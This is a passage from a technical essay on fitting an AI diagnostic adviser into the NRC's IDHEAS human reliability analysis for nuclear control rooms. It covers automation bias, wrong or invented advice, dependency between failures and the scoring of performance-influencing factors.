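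If the specialists believe a wrong diagnosis from the software, their error is a failure of understanding, even though it reaches the crew as an instruction from another team. The NRC points out that a command from one team can set off the whole series of mental functions in the team that receives it, so an analyst has to examine both teams. The crew may also find it harder to reject advice from a support centre than advice from a screen, especially if nobody mentions that it came from software.

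A loss of feedwater may develop too quickly for the support centre to help, since the centre has to be staffed first. A remote centre that monitors several plants around the clock could be involved from the start. If its staff use one version of the adviser and the control room uses another, the two teams could see different diagnoses of the same accident. The NRC lists the compatibility of computer systems among the mechanisms that interteam coordination relies on, so the fifth function already covers this problem. The adviser is then part of the teams' shared equipment, and the coordination that can fail is still between people.

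## Errors that the five failure modes do not hold

Most of the errors so far fit under one of the five functions, though placing some of them took an argument. Specialists disagree about whether that will always be so. The NRC calls IDHEAS-ECA technology neutral and IDHEAS-G "application-independent", since both start from the mental tasks people must do, whatever equipment they use. Bye (2026), who works at the Halden project, largely agrees in *AI and Operational Boundaries*. Bye accepts that digital controls and automation may create new failure modes, but doubts that building the same kinds of aid with AI adds any more.

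Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) argue in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* that human reliability analysis (HRA) methods have fixed categories for tasks and conditions, and that anything outside them is hard to include. An analyst could put an AI system under interface quality, complexity or training, but nobody set the numbers for those categories with AI in mind. Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new categories. The Nuclear AI Wiki goes further, claiming that no standard method can model an operator working with AI without modification.

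These positions conflict less than they seem to. Bye compares AI with earlier automation, which may already have been hard to analyze with the methods. Skogstad and colleagues mainly discuss methods that begin with task types or similar categories, whereas IDHEAS begins with mental functions. The dispute is easier to judge one error at a time.

### Three tests

An error fits IDHEAS if it passes three tests. The tests follow from the NRC's rules and from the qualities it wants in a failure mode, but they are not the NRC's own.

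1. The processor test: the failure of at least one processor describes the error. Otherwise the analyst has nowhere to enter it.
2. The counting test: when the analyst assesses each function as if the earlier ones had succeeded, the error falls under exactly one failure mode. If it falls under none, the risk model treats it as impossible, and if it falls under two, its probability goes in twice.
3. The attribute test: some attribute of the performance-influencing factors raises the probability of that failure mode when conditions make the error likely. Without one, the error has a place but the estimate stays the same however likely the error becomes.

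Almost any mistake made during a task passes the processor test, because the five top-level modes cover every failure of a mental function. The difficulties come from counting, missing attributes, and problems that begin before the task or continue after it ends.

| Candidate | Processor | Counted once | Attribute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has a place |
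| Failing to reconcile one's own view with the adviser's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has a place, usually under understanding |
| Asking the adviser the wrong question or giving it the wrong context | Yes | With an extra rule | Only through training | Has a place, but a poor basis for a number |
| Accepting invented facts in generated text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has a place |
| One wrong output that damages detection, understanding and decisionmaking | Several | No | Yes | The method holds the effects but not their shared cause |
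| The same wrong output spoiling later actions | Yes, in each action | Not within one action | Partly | Belongs to dependency analysis, which covers most cases |
| Gradual loss of unaided skill | No | No | Partly | A condition that causes errors, not an error itself |

### Wrong advice and unsettled disagreements

Following wrong advice is the error people worry about most, and it fits the method well. It counts as a failure of understanding, or of decisionmaking if the crew had judged the plant's state correctly. IDHEAS-G also has an attribute for information likely to be misleading or wrong.

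The NRC's list of detailed failure modes includes, under detection, failing to recognize that a primary cue other than an alarm is missing or misleading. If the plant's owner has made the displayed diagnosis the cue to act, an analyst could therefore classify belief in a false diagnosis as a detection failure. Understanding is still the better choice, because IDHEAS-ECA gives the information reliability factor no value for detection. An analyst who chose detection would pass the processor test but leave the misleading display out of the calculated error probability.

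The attribute describes the information but not how ready the crew is to accept it. Two crews with the same false display get the same score, even if one crew checks everything and the other has stopped checking. The argument about automation bias below largely concerns this omission.

Suppose next that the operators believe the plant has lost heat removal while the panel shows an ordinary trip, and they never settle which is right. Jafarli and Al-Douri warn in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* that adopting AI may create such conflicts between the system and its operator. The Nuclear AI Wiki proposes a new failure mode for these conflicts, "reconciliation failure", under teamwork.

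IDHEAS already covers this error under understanding. The NRC lists "Resolve conflicts in information" as one of the activities of understanding, and the detailed failure modes include leaving conflicts in the data unresolved and ending the search for data before reconciling discrepancies. The second of these modes can apply even if the adviser's diagnosis is a rival conclusion rather than a piece of data, because the NRC's description of it includes failing to revise a conclusion in light of new "viewpoints", a term that fairly describes a diagnosis on a screen. If the crew and the adviser agree about the state of the plant but disagree about what to do, the failure belongs to decisionmaking instead.

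A crew can also reconcile the two views correctly but finish too late. No cognitive failure mode fits this case, because the operators misjudged nothing. IDHEAS covers it separately by estimating the probability that an action takes longer than the time available and combining that with the probability of a cognitive failure. The feedwater crew would use some of its spare minutes resolving its disagreement with the display's advice. An analyst who has lengthened the estimated response time to account for this delay should not also raise the probability of misunderstanding for it.

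### Questions and invented facts

When an adviser answers typed questions, the operator can make a new kind of mistake by asking the wrong question or leaving out relevant information. For example, an operator might ask whether an auxiliary feedwater pump is running instead of asking about flow. The adviser correctly answers that the pump is running, but a closed valve keeps the water from reaching the steam generators. An operator might also ask why the steam generator levels are falling without mentioning that the flow reading looks suspect.

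The processor test is easy to pass. The NRC includes "communicating or chatting" among its examples of acquiring information, which is part of detection. An operator who asks about the wrong thing has a wrong idea of what to look for (D1) or has chosen the wrong source (D2).

Classifying these errors is harder because operators' questions often come from what they already believe. An operator convinced that an ordinary trip has occurred asks about ordinary trips, gets answers that fit, and becomes more convinced. A failure of understanding has then damaged the gathering of information, which reverses the order that the NRC's rule relies on. An analyst could count the error as a failure of detection when the operator wanted a plain fact, and as a failure of understanding when the question rested on a diagnosis. This stretches the method only a little, because the NRC's account of understanding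 already allows people to go back for more data. If the plant logs the typed questions, the analyst will have better evidence after an event than if the operator had only glanced at a gauge.

The attribute test is the main obstacle because no attribute covers how the operator's wording of a question affects the quality of a text assistant's information. The attributes for information describe conditions that are the same for every reader, as a gauge's value is, such as information that arrives late or points to the wrong diagnosis. An analyst could mark the training as inadequate if crews have not practised asking questions, but could not distinguish an assistant that copes with vague questions from one that does not.

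Language models can also invent facts. The assistant might report that a colleague restarted a pump at ten past two when nobody did. Bye sees this as a difference between language models and other machine learning. Developers can test, to some extent, whether a classifier gives the same output for the same input, but a language model can always produce something false. Bye adds that 94 percent accuracy would be far too low for nuclear process control, where engineers talk about failure rates of around one in a million.

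That difference greatly affects how often the adviser is wrong, but it has less effect on how the operator's error fits the method. An operator who accepts an invented pump start has taken false information as data, which is a failure at U1, and the attribute for unreliable information applies. The invented start may be easier to catch than the stuck flow sensor, because a working flow gauge will contradict it if someone checks.

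*Human Reliability Analysis*, another page of the same wiki, would treat these errors as three new human failure events: following incorrect AI advice, overriding correct advice and failing to detect a hallucination. An operator who acts on advice that contains a hallucinated fact commits the first and third errors together, so a model with both events would count one mistake twice. None of the three is a human failure event in the PRA's sense, because each is only a way that an action already in the model can fail.

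### The case for automation bias as a failure mode

The wiki also proposes making automation bias a failure mode under decisionmaking. A stronger proposal would make it a sixth mode alongside the existing five.

1. People who use an automated aid make errors of omission, when it gives no prompt, and errors of commission, when its prompt is wrong. Both have the same cause, which is that the output replaces the person's own search for information.
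2. This cause can affect every stage of the work, from watching the gauges to checking that the coolant is flowing.
3. IDHEAS-ECA spreads the resulting errors over several failure modes, so no single number shows how much of the risk comes from reliance on the adviser.
4. Failure modes should be specific enough to separate failures that arise in different conditions.
5. Automation bias should therefore be a separate failure mode.

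Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) supports the first premise. It cites a systematic review that found automation bias in many fields, even when users knew that the system was imperfect and had contradictory evidence in front of them. There is little doubt that the behaviour exists, but it is less certain that it has a single cause. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, training significantly reduced only errors of commission. If errors of omission and commission had the same cause, one would expect training to reduce both.

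The last of the four premises is the NRC's own standard, but the main objection to the proposal depends on a different premise, that failure modes should not overlap.

According to the objection, automation bias explains why a function failed and is not a separate way of failing. The NRC already treats biases such as overconfidence as mechanisms behind a failure rather than as failure modes. Adding it as a sixth mode would also count errors twice. If 2 percent of crews believed a false diagnosis, and an analyst entered that failure under both understanding and automation bias, the formula would give an error probability of 1 − 0.98², or about 4 percent.

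A case that Stein describes for another purpose supports the objection. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after an automated system misclassified the aircraft as threats. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in the system, and traced that trust to training that put too little emphasis on independent checks. An IDHEAS analyst could record the belief in a false classification as a failure of understanding, and the poor training as a condition that made it more likely, without needing a sixth mode.

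The NRC could avoid the double counting by redefining failure of understanding to exclude errors caused by reliance on the adviser, but an analyst would then have to know why a crew went wrong before deciding where to count the error. The plant's records might look the same whether a crew accepted "ordinary trip" unchecked, which is automation bias, or checked it against the stuck flow gauge, which is not.

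A better reply drops the proposed failure mode but still objects that the method does not adequately account for automation bias. If the bias is a mechanism, the method still has to represent what strengthens it, such as a long run of correct advice. The NRC lists biases only under decisionmaking, although the students Skitka tested showed the effect in what they noticed and the radiologists showed it in what they concluded. Reclassifying the bias as a mechanism does not change the estimated human error probability, which changes only if an attribute of a performance-influencing factor does.

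The objection is right that five failure modes are enough at the top level. The lowest level has room for an addition, since the NRC expects that new applications may need more specific modes. One could be "accepts the adviser's output without comparing it with plant indications", placed under U4, where operators verify their conclusions. An observer in a simulator could record this behaviour, with eye tracking if necessary, without guessing at motives. The mode would not include a crew that checked the wrong gauge. Analysts could then collect data on reliance without counting anything twice.

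### One false display and three damaged functions

The fifth candidate is a single wrong output that harms several functions. In the feedwater case, the false "ordinary trip" could draw attention away from the levels, supply the wrong diagnosis and make restoring feedwater look less urgent. Each effect has its processors, but the effects are hard to add up.

The formula for a critical task is exactly right if each probability is strictly conditional, so that the probability for understanding describes only crews that have already detected everything correctly. In practice, analysts work out each probability from its own table by marking the attributes that apply. The tables don't account for the fact that a crew that detected everything correctly has already resisted the false display once, so combining the probabilities treats the functions as if they failed independently.

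Suppose, with invented numbers, that the display is wrong in 5 percent of events and misleads 30 percent of the crews that see the wrong output. Every crew that it misleads goes wrong in all three functions, and crews make no other errors. The true probability of failure is 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015. An analyst who asks how often each function fails will get 0.015 three times, and the formula gives:

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 0.044

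The estimate is almost three times too high. An analyst who strictly applied the NRC's rule about earlier functions would enter 0.015 for detection and zero for the others, and get the right answer. Doing so requires a decision about the shared cause, which the analyst cannot get from the tables.

The same false display can also make the estimate too low, which is a worse problem in a safety analysis than an overestimate. This can happen when analysts give credit for catching errors. The NRC lets them divide a failure mode's probability by a recovery factor if the crew has a way to correct the error, a cue that something is wrong, people to notice it and enough time. Suppose an analyst expects the supervisor's review to catch nine in ten misdiagnoses, which reduces the probability from 0.015 to 0.0015. If the supervisor reads the same panel and catches only half of them, the probability should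 be 0.0075, five times as high. The NRC warns that recovery is less likely when it depends on the same context as the original error, but the analyst has to notice that the adviser is part of that context.

The Nuclear AI Wiki sensibly proposes adding a branch to the accident model for whether the AI's recommendation is correct. The analyst would estimate the crew's error probability once for right advice and once for wrong advice, and weight the two by how often each kind of advice occurs. On the branch with wrong advice, the analyst can see that the supposed checks share a source. The wiki also proposes a branch for whether the operator follows the advice. This second branch needs care, because the error probability for wrong advice already includes the chance that the operator follows it.

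### The same wrong output in later actions

A false display may stay on the screen for an hour and lead to more than one error. In the feedwater accident, a crew that believes auxiliary feedwater is running has no reason to restore it or to start feed and bleed. A PRA could represent these two omissions as separate human failure events, but multiplying their probabilities would treat them as independent when both result from the same mistake.

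HRA handles this through dependency analysis, which estimates how failing one action changes the chance of failing the next. The NRC's model, in Appendix K of IDHEAS-G, has three types of dependency. In the first, consequential dependency, the result of one failure directly affects the next action. In the second, two actions compete for the same resource, such as water or staff. In the third, cognitive dependency, the reasoning behind the first failure carries over to the next action. This type fits a lasting false belief. The analyst checks whether the first failure has changed the second action's definition, feasibility, available time, critical tasks, failure modes or attributes, and then recalculates the probability of failing the second action.

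Kichline, Xing and Chang turned the model into a procedure in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (2021). They explain in a later summary, *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), that analysts first check whether the two actions share a function, system, location or procedure, involve the same people, or happen close together in time. If none of these applies, the actions count as independent.

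The feedwater crew's two actions are related in nearly every one of these ways. The analyst can then use a screening table. If the first failure leaves the crew with a biased mental model, the table adds a probability of 0.05. If parts of the scenario have also become unfamiliar, it adds 0.1, and if the mental model is wrong because the two actions share the same reasoning, it adds 0.3. With an illustrative probability of 0.004 for failing to start feed and bleed, the highest level gives:

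1 − (1 − 0.004) × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.303

If the probability of failing to restore feedwater is also 0.004, the chance of both failures rises about 75-fold, from 0.000016 to about 0.0012.

The table also lists reasons to leave out a dependency, and an analyst could apply them too readily here. The first is that crews train for the second action in scenarios where the first has failed. Kichline and colleagues give feed and bleed as their example. That reason is sound for a crew that knows it has lost feedwater, but the misled crew does not know, so it does not use that training. The second is that diverse cues between the actions may correct a wrong mental model. The falling steam generator levels are such a cue, but the stuck flow gauge is not.

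The procedure has two gaps. None of the five relationships covers a shared source of information. Suppose a remote support centre and a control room crew act hours apart, in different places, on different systems and under different procedures, after reading the same false diagnosis. An analyst who answered the questions literally would call their failures independent. Treating the adviser as a shared resource does not help much, because that type of dependency concerns resources that run short, and one team can read the advice without leaving less for the next.

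The other gap arises because the analysis starts from a failure. If the crew succeeds at the first action despite the false display, the model has no failure from which to trace an effect, even though the display is still wrong when the second action is due. A branch for whether the advice is correct would also cover this case if it applied to every later action that uses the adviser.

A rule from Kichline and colleagues could serve as a pattern. If two actions use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and the crew has had no chance to recover, the analyst sets the probability of the second failure to 1. Two actions that rely on the same false display are a close parallel, but the display does not count as a procedure unless the plant's owner has written it into one. The guidance may still change, since the NRC requested public comment on it in November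 2025 in *Research Information Letter Report* (2025).

### Skill that fades between accidents

An operator who has not diagnosed a fault unaided for three years may have lost skill, but this is not yet an error because no processor has failed. The loss shows only when the adviser is wrong or unavailable, perhaps as a narrow search or a missing mental model, and the analyst then counts the error under whichever function failed first. Loss of skill therefore belongs among the conditions that make errors more likely, and the factors for training and scenario familiarity can represent some of it.

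The five failure modes represent change over time badly. An analyst who scores the training factor when the plant installs an adviser may leave the score alone for years, while the crew's ability to work without the adviser declines. Skogstad and colleagues describe a gradual drift in which people trust the automation more, react more slowly and become less likely to take control, until they are in charge only in name. This description fits automation that acts by itself better than it fits an adviser, since the feedwater crew still works every control. An adviser's users may instead lose practice in searching for and weighing evidence. Skogstad and colleagues add that the software may change too, because an AI system reaches its full potential only if it can keep learning, and any analysis of it would soon be out of date. A plant could avoid this second problem by freezing the adviser between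 reviews.

The concern that skill will fade is stronger than the evidence for it. Stein argues that staff who leave routine checks to AI may lose the ability to notice its failures, but is writing about regulatory reviewers and offers no measurements of their skill. Stein also cites the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, whose crew did not make the necessary manual recovery after the autopilot disconnected, but cautions against explaining the accident by automation bias alone. Bye asks, without answering, whether a generation that has only ever monitored and reviewed will still be able to step in.

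Stein recommends that reviewers regularly do some of their work without AI, and that their organizations track how often they accept its output and how many planted errors they catch. Control room crews already train on simulators, so a plant could run some sessions with the adviser switched off and others with it giving wrong advice, then use the results to update the training score. Bye suggests an assistant that gives good and bad advice in random order so that operators have to stay alert, and calls this a wild idea. Using it in a working control room would mean giving operators wrong advice on purpose, but it would make a useful simulator exercise.

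## How the performance-influencing factors would be scored

Once the analyst has assigned an error to a failure mode, the error's probability depends on how the analyst scores the performance-influencing factors. A machine-learning adviser that doesn't change those scores won't change the estimated risk, however much it changes what the crew does. IDHEAS-ECA scores the factors with six short equations and fifteen tables of values. Some table entries fit an adviser well, others apply to the wrong mental function, and a few that an analyst would want are missing.

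### The calculation

The analyst starts with one failure mode, such as failure of understanding, and looks up a probability for each of the three base factors:

P_base = 1 − (1 − P_INF) × (1 − P_SF) × (1 − P_TC)

INF stands for information availability and reliability, SF for scenario familiarity and TC for task complexity. A factor contributes zero if none of its attributes applies. If all three contribute zero, the NRC sets P_base to its minimum of 0.0001 for detection and action execution, and 0.001 for understanding, decisionmaking and interteam coordination. The NRC assumes that a crew with peer checking and supervision cannot do better than this.

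The other 17 factors then raise the base probability:

P_mode = P_base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + … + (wₙ − 1)] ÷ R

Each w is the weight of one attribute, which is a ratio of error rates:

w = (error rate with the attribute) ÷ (error rate without it)

The method adds the amounts by which the weights exceed 1 instead of multiplying the weights. If a crew starts at the lowest error probability for understanding, 0.001, and has two attributes with weights of 2 and 1.5, the result is 0.001 × (1 + 1 + 0.5), or 0.0025. The recovery factor, R, is 1 unless the analyst credits the crew with catching its own error.

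The remaining equations combine the failure modes into a task, the critical tasks into a cognitive error probability P_c, and that probability with the time term P_t:

P_task = 1 − (1 − P_mode 1) × (1 − P_mode 2) × …

P_c = 1 − (1 − P_task 1) × (1 − P_task 2) × …

P = 1 − (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_t)

P_t is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available when the crew works at a normal pace. Errors that people make because they feel hurried belong in P_c, where time pressure has its own weights.

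### Entries that an adviser could trigger

The table lists the entries most relevant to an adviser. A plain number is a starting probability from a base factor, and a number after a multiplication sign is a weight. The table leaves out interteam coordination because the feedwater crew works alone.

| Code | Attribute | Detection | Understanding | Decision-making | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
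| Inf2 | Key information is misleading or inaccurate | none | 0.3 | 0.3 | none |
| SF4 | Bias towards a wrong strategy, or a mismatched mental model | none | 0.026 | 0.026 | none |
| C16 | Conflicting information, cues or symptoms | none | 0.1 | none | none |
| SIC1 | System departs from its intended behaviour in unusual circumstances | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | × 1.1 |
| SIC3 | System is too complex or opaque to predict | none | × 2 | none | none |
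| SIC4 | Ways the system can fail are not transparent | none | × 2 | none | none |
| HSI7 | Inconsistent interpretation of displays | none | × 5.7 | none | none |
| HSI15 | Unclear allocation of functions between people and automation | none | none | none | × 9 |
| PG7 | No guidance to seek confirming data when data may mislead | none | × 30 | × 30 | none |
| TE7 | Poor training on the limits and failures of information sources | × 14 | none | none | none |
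| TE9 | No training to seek confirmation before dismissing critical data | none | × 10 | × 10 | none |
| TE10 | Data collection ends too early because of poor training on system failures | none | × 15 | none | none |
| WP1 | Lack of self-checking or cross-checking | × 10 | × 1.15 | × 1.15 | × 10 |

### False and conflicting information

Inf2 has four levels, with starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The highest level applies when key information is misleading or inaccurate, as with a false "ordinary trip" on the panel. Entering it under both understanding and decisionmaking would count one mistake twice and give a combined probability of 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

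In the feedwater case, however, the flow gauge is also wrong. An analyst would enter 0.3 for the information factor both for a crew that has only the stuck gauge and for a crew that also has an adviser repeating its false reading, even though the second crew has more reason to believe the reading.

Analysts could also disagree when every gauge works and only the adviser is wrong, perhaps because the event is unlike its training data. Inf2 concerns "key information". One analyst might count the displayed diagnosis as key information and enter 0.3. Another might reason that the procedure relies on the gauges, find nothing wrong with them, and enter the minimum of 0.001. Their estimates differ by a factor of 300 because they interpret "key information" differently. Simulator sessions could settle the question for a particular plant by showing whether crews use the diagnosis to choose their procedure.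 If they do, it is key information, even if the written procedure never mentions it.

The lower levels of Inf2 depend partly on what the crew knows. The value of 0.05 applies when a source could be unreliable and people are likely to recognize this. An analyst could use it for a crew that knows which events the adviser handles badly, and keep 0.3 for a crew that doesn't. These scores would not distinguish a crew that still checks the panel from one that has stopped.

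C16, conflicting information, also seems to fit, because the falling steam generator levels contradict the display. But the 0.05 level of Inf2 also includes conflicts in key information, so an analyst could easily count the same conflict twice. Adding C16 to the highest level of Inf2 raises the probability of misunderstanding from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.37, although the contradiction is the crew's best chance of discovering that the display is wrong. A crew whose instruments all gave the same false information would be scored at 0.3. Conflict makes understanding harder when the alternative is clear and correct information, but here the alternative is consistent and false information, so conflict makes understanding easier. The NRC acknowledges that adding the effects of factors together is an approximation and that interactions between them need more work. Until it models this interaction,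 an analyst should leave C16 out once the highest level of Inf2 applies.

### The attribute closest to automation bias

SF4 covers a bias or preference for a wrong strategy and a mismatched mental model. It applies if the adviser leads operators to assume an "ordinary trip" before they have looked at the levels. Its value is only 0.026, so combined with the 0.3 for misleading information, it raises the probability of misunderstanding to about 0.32.

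Some of the error rates behind the attribute are much higher. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that uses language models to estimate base probabilities, reproduces several rows from the NRC's error database. In one pair of rows, experts estimated that people following emergency procedures dismiss or discount critical data at a rate of 0.25 when they have formed an inappropriate bias and have no confirming information, and 0.0016 when they have formed no bias. In another pair, for ending data collection too early, the rates were 0.0082 and 0.00035. Dismissing critical data is the closer match for a crew that sees the falling levels and explains them away.

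The 0.25 describes people who were biased and also lacked confirming information. If an analyst marks both SF4 and TE9, the lack of training to seek confirmation, the equation gives 0.026 × 10, or 0.26. This is close to 0.25, so 0.026 may be reasonable for a biased crew that still looks for confirmation but too low for a crew that relies on the panel.

The NRC's method gives SF4 no value for detection. Yet one of the reproduced database rows links SF4 to a detection error rate of 0.2, for railway operators who began a new shift and didn't check hardware unless someone had specified the check. An operator who looks at the levels only when the panel mentions them is making much the same mistake, but an analyst can't use SF4 to represent a crew that has become complacent because the panel is blank.

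### Opaque software

SIC3 and SIC4 both apply to machine-learning software, because operators cannot predict what it will display in every plant state and may not know how it fails. Each attribute has a weight of 2, so marking both triples the probability of misunderstanding, from 0.001 to 0.003 for a crew that starts at the minimum.

The weights apply only to understanding. This is reasonable for a control system whose behaviour puzzles operators, but an opaque adviser can also affect what people look for and whether they accept a recommended step. HSI7, inconsistent interpretation of displays, is also useful. Its weight of 5.7 would suit a panel where one operator reads "92 percent" as the chance of being right and another reads it as a score relative to other faults.

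SIC1 covers a system that does not behave as intended under special conditions, which is almost exactly the best-known weakness of machine-learning software. Its weight is 1.1 for all four functions, so an adviser that fails outside its training data would raise each probability by a tenth.

That 1.1 is a placeholder, which the NRC uses where published research indicates that an attribute harms performance but provides no numbers. It uses 1.2 where researchers have measured some harm, such as a higher workload, but the measurements cannot be converted to error rates. The true effect could be larger or smaller. Since the weights add, even ten attributes at 1.1 would only double the probability. An analyst should therefore treat a placeholder as an unknown and run a sensitivity test when several appear. Chang (2024), of the NRC, says work on the IDHEAS methods is currently focused on estimating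 error probabilities, so measured values may eventually replace some placeholders.

### What a missing check is worth

Several entries concern whether people verify what they see, and their weights range from 1.15 to 30.

PG7 has the largest weight, 30. It applies when the data may mislead and the procedure doesn't tell operators to seek confirming data. The feedwater crew's procedures require it to verify auxiliary flow, but the stuck gauge is the one that shows that flow. An analyst could fairly mark PG7 unless the procedure also has the crew compare the displayed diagnosis with the steam generator levels. Adding that instruction would remove the weight, which makes it the easiest improvement in the tables.

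TE9 and TE10 cover the same weakness from the training side. TE10 fits a crew that stops collecting data as soon as the panel offers a diagnosis, provided that the cause is poor training on how systems fail. The trouble comes when an analyst marks everything that seems to apply. With SF4 as the starting point and PG7, TE9 and TE10 all marked, the equation gives:

0.026 × (1 + 29 + 9 + 14) ≈ 1.38

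The equation has no upper limit, so it can produce probabilities above 1. At the highest level of Inf2, the starting probability is 0.3, and PG7 alone multiplies it by 30 to give 9. Any combined multiplier above about 3.3 would take that starting probability past 1. The analyst would have to cap the result, and the capped estimate would no longer respond to better training or a better procedure.

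The NRC tells analysts to score the base factors first and then skip any other attribute that a base factor already represents. For a false display, this suggests using Inf2 alone and letting its level reflect the crew's guidance and training. The analyst would enter 0.3 if the crew has neither, and 0.05 if it has a procedure step and practice in comparing the diagnosis with the levels. The plant would then get sixfold credit for the improvement instead of thirtyfold, but the result would stay within range.

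A crew's habits have much smaller weights. WP1, which covers crews that don't practise self-checking or cross-checking, multiplies the probability of detection and execution errors by 10, so it suits the operators at Halden who put their paper procedure aside. For understanding and decisionmaking, the weight is only 1.15. If a crew stops comparing the panel's diagnosis with anything, the probability of misunderstanding rises by 15 percent when the analyst records a lack of cross-checking, but becomes 30 times as high when the analyst records a lack of guidance to seek confirming data.

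### Weights that apply to the wrong function

TE7 describes almost word for word what operators need to learn about an adviser, namely the limits of its data and the ways it can fail. Its weight of 14 applies only to detection, so it covers an operator who never looks at the levels because he doesn't know that the panel stays blank in some accidents, but not one who reads a false diagnosis accurately and believes it. The crew's ignorance of the software's limits causes the second error too, but the analyst has to represent that ignorance through TE10 or the level of Inf2.

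HSI15, unclear allocation of functions between people and automation, has a weight of 9 for action execution. An adviser that never operates equipment should not trigger it, as long as everyone knows it only advises. It would apply if operators could not tell the panel's proposed steps from completed ones. People can also be unsure who is supposed to judge the advice, but HSI15 has no weight for understanding or decisionmaking. The closest substitute is TF2, poor command and control, which includes unclear responsibilities and has a weight of 1.5 for every function.

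### Credit for good advice

The NRC allows credit for conditions that give people more chances to notice and correct an error. Otherwise, a helpful condition can only remove or soften an attribute, so a machine-learning adviser gets credit only where it can reduce a difficulty the crew has.

The starting error probability for understanding is 0.1 in a scenario that crews rarely meet and 0.01 in one that they have trained on but seldom perform. An adviser that names the fault and shows the expected symptoms might justify the lower value. Software that combines readings could also reduce the value for relational complexity, which rises from 0.02 when a person has to relate two things to 0.3 for more than four. At the decision stage, the NRC notes that an analyst could represent hesitation over feed and bleed with C25, competing or conflicting goals, which has a value of 0.14. A correct recommendation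 to start feed and bleed might reduce that value, although nobody has measured whether it does.

A well-practised accident leaves little to gain. In its feedwater example the NRC already puts understanding at the floor of 0.001, so even a perfect adviser could not lower that figure. Let q be the chance that the advice is wrong. The probability of misunderstanding with an adviser is then:

P = q × P_wrong + (1 − q) × P_right

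If P_right is already at the floor, any q above zero raises the estimate. With a wrong diagnosis in 5 percent of events and the 0.3 from Inf2, the estimate is about 0.016. For an unfamiliar accident, suppose the crew's failure probability is 0.1 without an adviser, 0.01 with a right diagnosis, and 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.37, with a wrong one. The adviser then lowers the estimate if it is wrong less than a quarter of the time. IDHEAS-ECA thus favours advisers for accidents that crews don't practise, which are probably also the hardest for developers to simulate and test.

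The display can also make the task harder. The NRC's detection attribute for competing signals has a starting error probability of 0.003 for fewer than seven signals and 0.01 for seven to eleven. The feedwater crew already tracks five, so also having to watch the diagnosis and the time remaining would bring the total to seven and more than triple the starting probability. A countdown could create the sense of urgency that triggers a weight of 2 on detection and understanding and 3 on execution, or it could calm a crew that wrongly thinks it has no time.

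The other way to credit an adviser is through the recovery factor R, for instance when the panel alerts a crew that has overlooked the levels. The NRC provides no reference values for R. In a related method for licensed crews, experts estimated factors of 2 to 20, depending on the failure and the conditions. The NRC also warns that its tables already reflect people checking their own and each other's work, so an extra factor may count the same checking twice. An alert could justify an extra factor if it drew on sensors other than those the crew had misread.

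### The worksheet's ready-made answers

The NRC's worksheet for documenting the analysis includes sentences that analysts may copy when the action takes place in the main control room. The suggested entry is "no impact" for both system transparency, on the grounds that training should make the system's response transparent to operators, and the human-system interface, on the grounds that the control room's design complies with regulatory requirements. Similar sentences cover tools, training, teamwork, work processes and multitasking, and another covers procedures when crews follow the emergency operating procedures.

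An analyst who copies these sentences sets aside SIC3, SIC4, HSI15, PG7, TE7, TE9 and TE10 without considering the adviser. The adviser can then affect the calculation only through the base factors. In the feedwater example, the NRC treats information as reliable and complete because it comes from control room indications. If the analyst reuses that reasoning, Inf2 is removed too, and the adviser has no effect on the calculation.

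The wording is optional, and the NRC did not write it with learned software in mind. Its reasons are sound for a conventional control room, but training can teach operators how a pump responds to a switch more completely than how learned software responds to every combination of readings. Compliance with design requirements supports a "no impact" score for the interface only if the review covered the adviser's display.

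Some evidence also counts against the default for ordinary digital displays. In the Chinese event reports that Xiao and colleagues analysed, the odds of a procedural deviation were 2.35 times as high in events with an interface problem as in events without one. An analyst cannot use 2.35 as a weight, because it comes from comparing reported events with each other, not error rates during normal work. The result does suggest that a licensed plant's interface can contribute to errors.

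Multitasking should be reconsidered for the same reason. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that complacency about automation arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The feedwater crew tries to restore feedwater while it watches for the feed and bleed limit. The tables include a weight of 3 to 30 on understanding for people who diagnose a problem while doing something else, but in the suggested sentence all attention is on bringing the reactor to a safe condition.

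Under the NRC's guidance on uncertainty, an analyst who leaves out an attribute that might matter, even with a good justification, should add it back, recalculate every human failure event it affects, and rerun the risk model to see how much the result changes. For a control room with an adviser, that test should include at least Inf2, SIC4, PG7 and TE7.

### Three attributes to add

The tables have no adequate entry for three conditions that would strongly affect reliance: the adviser's accuracy in the kind of scenario under analysis, whether its stated confidence matches that accuracy, and the crew's past experience of its errors. The NRC expects new applications to need new attributes, and IDHEAS-G lists refining the performance-influencing factors among the areas that need further research. The attributes below are proposals and not part of any NRC method.

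| Proposed attribute | Factor it would join | Failure modes affected | Measurement that would set the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser is often wrong or silent in this type of scenario | Information availability and reliability | Detection, understanding, decisionmaking, execution | Share of wrong or missing outputs in simulated scenarios of this type, and crews' error rates for each kind of fault |
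| Stated confidence does not match accuracy | Human-system interface | Understanding, decisionmaking | Gap between stated confidence and the share of correct outputs, and crews' error rates at different gaps |
| The crew has seen few of the adviser's errors, or many false alarms | Training | Detection, understanding, decisionmaking, execution | Error rates of crews with different histories when they face the same output |

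**Accuracy in this type of scenario.** An overall accuracy figure is of little use because it mostly reflects routine disturbances. Developers would have to freeze the software and run it on many versions of the accident, including versions with stuck sensors and unavailable equipment. If it makes no errors in n independent runs, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. Showing that it is wrong less than once in 100 losses of feedwater would therefore take about 300 runs without an error. Near-copies of the same run would not count as independent.

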